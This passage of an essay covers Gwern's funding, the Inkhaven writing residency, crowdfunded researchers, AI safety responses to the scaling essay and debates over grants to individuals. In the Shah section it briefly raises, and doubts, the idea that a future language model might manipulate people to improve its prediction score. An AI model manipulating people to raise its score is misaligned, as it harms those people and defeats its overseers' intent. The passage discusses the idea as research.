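The move also took up some of Gwern's time. Early in 2025, Ben Pace and others at Lightcone asked Gwern to take part in Inkhaven, a residency they were planning in which residents would have to publish at least 500 words every day or leave. Gwern agreed to coach and let the organisers advertise this, then helped screen a few applicants. During the residency, in November 2025, Gwern held office hours for one or two hours roughly every other day, open to anyone on any topic.

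Gwern thought it went well but found that it cut into writing time more than expected, and planned to do less at the next one. The office hours can only have taken 15 to 30 hours over the month, and much of the lost time presumably went to everything around them, such as hanging around to chat. Gwern wanted to avoid "public intellectual syndrome" and didn't define the phrase, but had warned Patel about writers who travel to book signings and publicity events instead of doing the reading for their next work.

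Inkhaven fits what Gwern had told Patel about wanting more writers. In an opening speech, Gwern told the residents to notice when something surprises them, write down good jokes and questions before they forget them, and turn anything they have explained three times into an essay. None of this requires Bitcoin, but attending Inkhaven requires a free month, which is hard for many people to arrange. In *I Went To A Writing Retreat And All I Got Are These 30 Blogposts*, theguyforthis describes going to the second Inkhaven because of trouble sitting down to write reliably.

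The second residency ran in April 2026. According to Slime Mold Time Mold's *links for april 2026* (2026), about 55 residents took part and only one failed to publish every day. That completion rate is remarkable given how many people Gwern has seen abandon projects, though a 500-word post is a much smaller task than an experiment.

It's hard to tell how much Gwern's own writing has suffered. *Blog Posts*, the site's index of short pieces, lists 19 for 2025, none after 6 July, and the next is dated 14 January 2026. But the gap began four months before Inkhaven, and six of the 19 date from May, when Gwern started spending more time in the Bay Area. The index also lists two pieces from April 2026, during the second residency, and it leaves out longer work.

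Gwern was still thanking Patreon donors in *July 2026 News* (2026), a monthly newsletter of links and site changes. The new work that month was eight comics and a script that covers any web page in paper marbling. Few employers would have commissioned this work, but the donors apparently accept it.

### Two other researchers with paying readers

Andy Matuschak and Elizabeth Van Nostrand have both published more about their funding than Gwern has. Matuschak designs software to help people read, remember and think. He helped build iOS at Apple, led research at the education non-profit Khan Academy, and has worked independently since 2019. Van Nostrand, who interviewed Gwern about self-experiments, researches health and science questions for clients and for her blog, Aceso Under Glass.

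Most researchers answer to a few grant committees, but Matuschak wrote in *Three years of crowdfunded research* (2023) that he answers to "hundreds of internet strangers". With so many small patrons, he needn't worry about any one of them, whereas at Khan Academy he and his colleagues worried about pleasing a few very large donors. But he doesn't know how fast his patrons expect him to make progress or how far they will let his interests stray. He thinks he mustn't act on his guesses anyway, because dropping a slow project to keep patrons happy would make for terrible research.

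In *Please support this blog (with money)*, on Aceso Under Glass, Van Nostrand explains that clients pay her for answers they can use immediately, while grantmakers pay for more speculative projects of her own choosing. She asked readers for money in 2024, after illness kept her from working for months and cost her about $100,000. She refused to put up a paywall, particularly for health research, because it would shut out the people who most need the help. In *evn general support application*, she wrote that she wanted income "not dependent on particular output".

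Matuschak's income is the steadier of the two. In 2020 his patrons were already paying him about as much as a graduate student's fellowship. By the end of 2022 his income was between a graduate student's and a junior professor's, but it had stopped growing. About 2% of his patrons left each month, whatever he did, and fewer new people were visiting his membership page.

Such an income levels off when as many patrons leave each month as join. If 2% of patrons leave each month and ten new ones join (an invented figure), membership stops growing at 500. To increase it further, a researcher has to keep finding new readers, and Matuschak considers that focus toxic to research.

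Matuschak also found that visitors were several times less likely to sign up and stay when he presented membership as a plain request for donations, as he did in early 2020, than after he began offering patrons extra essays. Even so, most patrons told him they were paying mainly to support the research. Gwern's Patreon, with no paywall and almost no advertising, was much like Matuschak's plain request, so the $1,000 a month it brought in may be a poor measure of what Gwern's readers would have paid.

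Van Nostrand had only 28 patrons when she made her appeal, who together paid about $400 per post. Grants were far larger but less dependable. In April 2024 Lightspeed Grants gave her $35,000 for one project and $3,000 for another, but by August the funder no longer existed. Small donors gave $646 that September.

Neither of them has been able to do without grants altogether. A grant from Emergent Ventures covered Matuschak's first year while he built up patrons. He wrote in *Reflections on 2020 as an independent researcher* (2021) that the application, which included an interview with Tyler Cowen, took a couple of hours and the decision a few days, quite unlike his experience with foundations. If his patrons' support fell too far, he would apply for grants again before trying to market himself.

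Van Nostrand worried that donations from readers would lead grantmakers to give her less. She asked two grantmakers, who both thought there would typically be no effect, and one guessed that even in an extreme case the cut would be 20% to 30%. She later got a grant through the funding site Manifund to extend her work on chaos theory, which she wrote there "would otherwise have run out of money in August". A client paid for another project, and in February 2026 she was writing for *Asterisk Magazine*.

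Matuschak has been as wary as Gwern of offering himself as a model. He could take the risk because he had saved during a decade in the technology industry, owned his home and had a wife with a stable career. But he thinks many more people in senior technology jobs could do the same, and that he could have managed without patrons if he had stayed at Apple about five more years and then lived on the interest from his savings. Others could copy that more easily than Gwern's reliance on Bitcoin, but only if they could earn a salary like Apple's.

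Matuschak also misses having colleagues. His patrons know his work well enough to discuss its unfinished parts, but he calls this a poor substitute for a good university department and its lunch table. In 2021 he doubted that "independent researcher" was a stable or desirable long-term identity. On his home page, which lists dozens of essays written since then, he still describes himself as an independent researcher, funded by his patrons.

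## What have people in AI safety said about it?

People in AI safety have discussed Gwern's ideas in some detail, and critics of the field's largest funder have mentioned Gwern in arguments about grants. But there is little published comment on Gwern's frugal life.

### What researchers took from the scaling essay

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, gave the fullest response from a named researcher. In July 2021 he put Gwern's essay on the scaling hypothesis at the top of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He called the hypothesis "easily the most important hypothesis relevant to AI forecasting" and the essay the best public account of it he knew. He thought the hypothesis was already an unstated assumption in "bio anchors", a well-known method of forecasting advanced AI from the amount of compute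 that brains use.

Among other criticisms, Gwern wrote in the essay that DeepMind, Shah's employer, lacked the conviction to act on scaling. Shah summarised that criticism without disputing it, in a newsletter that carried a note that the views were his own. He broadly agreed that it was "a bit shocking" how few people took scaling seriously after GPT-3.

Shah saw much less effect on AI safety research. As far as he could tell, scaling had mainly made it more fashionable to expect advanced AI soon. He knew of three or four researchers who had changed what they worked on because they had changed their minds about the hypothesis, and thought there might be others. Gwern had wanted the essay to alert such researchers, so this is a modest result after a year. It's also hard to say how much Gwern contributed, because those researchers could have changed their minds by reading the GPT-3 paper.

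Safety researchers often start from the reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training, and ask what a system that wanted a high score would do. Shah also argued that this kind of analysis will probably give poor predictions if the scaling hypothesis is right, because the training data would then shape a model much more than the training objective does.

Shah set out the argument in the comments after a conversation with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Scaling produces strong abilities from huge amounts of almost free data, so a competitive safety method must use pretraining, the first stage of training on such data, somewhere in the process. Choosing an objective such as "predict the next word" takes only tens of bits of information, while the dataset contributes millions, so most of the differences between models should come from the data. Shah also compared each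 data point to an equation that constrains the parameters. With more data points than parameters, the equations should roughly determine the model.

GPT-3 barely meets that last condition, with fewer than two tokens of training text per parameter, and many of those tokens must be redundant. Shah was mostly interested in what follows if the argument is right. A model trained to predict the next word needn't be "trying" to predict it in any wider sense. In particular, he doubted that a future GPT would manipulate people into becoming more predictable to improve its score.

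Another commenter objected with an analogy to programming languages. Any general-purpose language can express the same programs, but each makes some programs easier to write. Similarly, many training objectives might be compatible with a safe model, but a few might make a safe model far more likely. Shah accepted that his argument didn't rule this out, though he still believed its conclusion.

The conclusion looks weaker than it did in 2021, because companies now add reinforcement learning after pretraining, and much of what the model learns at that stage depends on the reward function. Shah's argument may still be right about pretraining.

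### Gwern's name in the dispute over Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has been by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and not to enter new ones for the time being.

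That year the head of Lightcone, the organisation that later ran Inkhaven, wrote a long complaint about Open Philanthropy on LessWrong, a site where people in AI safety often debate. Somebody then reposted part of it on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. The critic could think of nobody who had created or shaped the field and could still get funding from Open Philanthropy. Gwern was one of thirteen people listed as examples of those who no longer could, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

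The critic argued that Open Philanthropy, to protect its reputation, had come to avoid people who might say something strange or controversial in public or annoy its allies. On this view, it would never state the policy, and grantees would have to infer it. Gwern, whose early essays had already put off employers, would be a poor candidate under such a policy, however good the work was.

The critic did not say that Gwern had ever applied, so this was a guess about how an application would fare. The critic also labelled the whole complaint as speculation about other people's motives, and had an interest in the matter because Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's support. A later clarification narrowed the claim considerably. The people listed might well get money for something, but not for the work they thought most important. The list was also imprecise in places, as it included the writer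 Joe Carlsmith, whom Open Philanthropy had been paying to write.

An AI company researcher replied that the claim was plainly wrong because many of the field's early figures, including Rohin Shah, worked for AI companies or governments and no longer needed grants. The critic answered that the incentives inside companies were even worse. The researcher's reply doesn't apply to Gwern, who had no such job and was living on savings and money from readers.

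Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that the organisation had been doing too little in that area. He said it was limited by its capacity to assess grants, partly because it had trouble hiring technical grantmakers. When the team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" projects it found.

This explanation seems at least as relevant to Gwern as the one about reputation. A few overworked grantmakers will naturally favour proposals that are ready to go, and a proposal to read papers all day and see what comes of it is far from ready. Favaloro was discussing technical research, though, and most of Gwern's work on AI is essays.

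The complaint is also partly out of date. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider work on whether AI systems could have moral status, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. It would also consider, case by case, a few smaller areas such as futurism and macrostrategy (the study of very large questions about humanity's future). Gwern's essays on AI would fit best under that last heading. But the announcement was about topics, so it doesn't address the critic's complaint about which people the funder would trust.

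### Should funders pay individuals?

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to individuals. In late 2024 one of its managers argued publicly that a fund like it had to exist. Most major funders' smallest grants run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than one person needs for a year, and some funders accept applications only at certain times or expect a long track record. The manager also wanted researchers outside the AI companies to have their own funding, because the companies employ so many safety researchers that people hoping for a job there may hesitate to criticise them.

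The manager estimated that a million dollars pays for about ten years of one person's work, at $100,000 a year. The fund could use it to support five to ten people who were training or changing careers and two to five full-time independent researchers. The manager considered this close to the minimum, and admitted that the same money would pay to deliver 200,000 or more malaria bednets.

The $100,000 matches the top of the range that Gwern had named for writing in San Francisco.

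The manager's evidence that such grants work was informal. If readers searched for the names of younger people they respected in the field together with the fund's name, they would find that many had received a grant early on. This test has the same selection problem as interviews with successful writers, since the people who got a grant and then disappeared don't come to mind.

In a LessWrong exchange from the same year, which wasn't about Gwern, one writer took the case for individuals much further. The writer claimed that thousands of talented young safety researchers had decent ideas and lacked only money. In the writer's view, they would be far less productive in a big non-profit, and by the time they had a good enough CV to win a grant, they would be duller and it would be too late. The writer argued that funders should give money to anyone with an idea and ask no questions.

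A researcher who had benefited from early-career grants disagreed, saying that funders had already tried this many times and that no field-changing research had come of it yet. The researcher called it a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines has to decide how long to keep playing one that hasn't paid out. The researcher wanted funders to set a higher standard for such grants and try other things too, partly because more people were now applying just for the money.

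The same researcher conceded that the failures were only weak evidence, because everybody had known success was unlikely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a funder makes 100 grants and none leads to a major result. If one grant in 20 normally succeeded, the chance of 100 failures would be about 0.6%, so the funder could safely rule out a success rate that high. If one in 200 succeeded, the chance would be 61%, and the funder would have learned almost nothing. One success in 200 might still be worth paying for if it were big enough.

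A third participant thought funders hadn't really tried it. Most of the grants in question paid people to learn skills or change careers, rather than to pursue their own odd ideas. This participant proposed commitments of at least two years with few required results. An experienced researcher would mentor each person lightly for a year or more and then judge how their thinking was developing, without requiring a finished research plan. The sceptical researcher liked this but saw it as a new programme, and warned that newcomers waste a lot of effort on original ideas before they understand why the old ones failed.

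Open Philanthropy had a programme for individuals at the time, designed for people on their way to a job. It paid for graduate study, unpaid internships, self-study and periods of exploration, at any career stage. The grants were normally one-off, and most lasted less than a year. When the programme paid for independent research, staff sometimes warned the recipient not to expect a renewal. They guessed that most recipients found paid work within a year.

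That arrangement may suit most people, but it could hardly have produced the scaling essay, because for most of the nine years before it Gwern would have had nothing on scaling to show a funder. The two-year proposal comes closer to supporting such work. It would also have suited Gwern in one respect, because a mentor could have seen how Gwern's thinking was developing from years of public essays on other subjects.

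The head of Lightcone also joined this exchange, and advised people not to leave a job on the promise of one year's funding from Open Philanthropy, saying it was safer to negotiate for two or three years or find a second funder. The advice is sensible for anyone without savings, whether or not the suspicions behind it are justified.

### New patrons in 2026

By 2026, people had come to expect employees of AI companies to start giving away large sums. Austin Chen (2026), in *Manifund Essay Prize*, wrote that funding in effective altruism "may soon skyrocket" as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares and OpenAI's new foundation began to spend. Chen, who builds the funding site Manifund, partnered with Inkhaven to offer three prizes of $500 for essays on subjects including how to handle this "torrent" of money.

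Jennifer Chen, who organises meetups, argued in *Notes on Patronage* that people who might want patronage should learn to think like artists looking for a patron, because many of the new donors would see the world much as they did. Her own work had relied mostly on a grantmaking fund, but the more experimental events depended on $10,000 from a friend, whose only condition was anonymity. The prize's organiser liked the comparison, and wrote in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* that "patronage" already described some of the field's funding and might soon describe much more of it.

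A grantmaker replying to Jennifer Chen's essay cited a startup founder's $100,000 gift to Gwern as an example of patronage that had worked. The remark is second-hand and undated. If it's accurate, and the gift is part of the six-figure total that Gwern reported after the interview, one rich admirer may have given a large share of that money. The total would then be weaker evidence that ordinary readers will support a writer, and somewhat stronger evidence that it's worth looking for a patron.

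Stein-Perlman's advice to new grantmakers in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) also favours searching for unusual people. He argued that most of the value in grantmaking comes from finding or creating projects many times better than the minimum a funder would accept, and much less from sorting borderline cases. For example, moving $1 million from a project just at the minimum to one ten times as good gains as much as adding $9 million in grants at that minimum. Moving it to a project 10% better gains the equivalent of $100,000. A donor who took this seriously would look for people like Gwern, who was too proud to advertise, instead of waiting for applications, though such people are hard to recognise before they are famous.

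### Reactions to the interview

The interview prompted little discussion of money on LessWrong. Achmiz (2024), in *Gwern Branwen interview on Dwarkesh Patel’s podcast*, posted a link there the day after the episode came out, and the post received 87 points and no comments. It used the version of the episode's title that leaves out the $12,000, but it included Patel's appeal for donations. The votes could have been for the scaling story, for Patel or simply for Gwern.

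Gwern reports hearing only positive reactions from people who mentioned the episode, as one would expect from people who chose to bring it up with the guest. When clips reappeared on Twitter in mid-2026, most of the comments were "extremely negative", according to Gwern's notes to the transcript. Gwern didn't say what the commenters disliked. It could have been the frugal life, the views on AI or the animated avatar.
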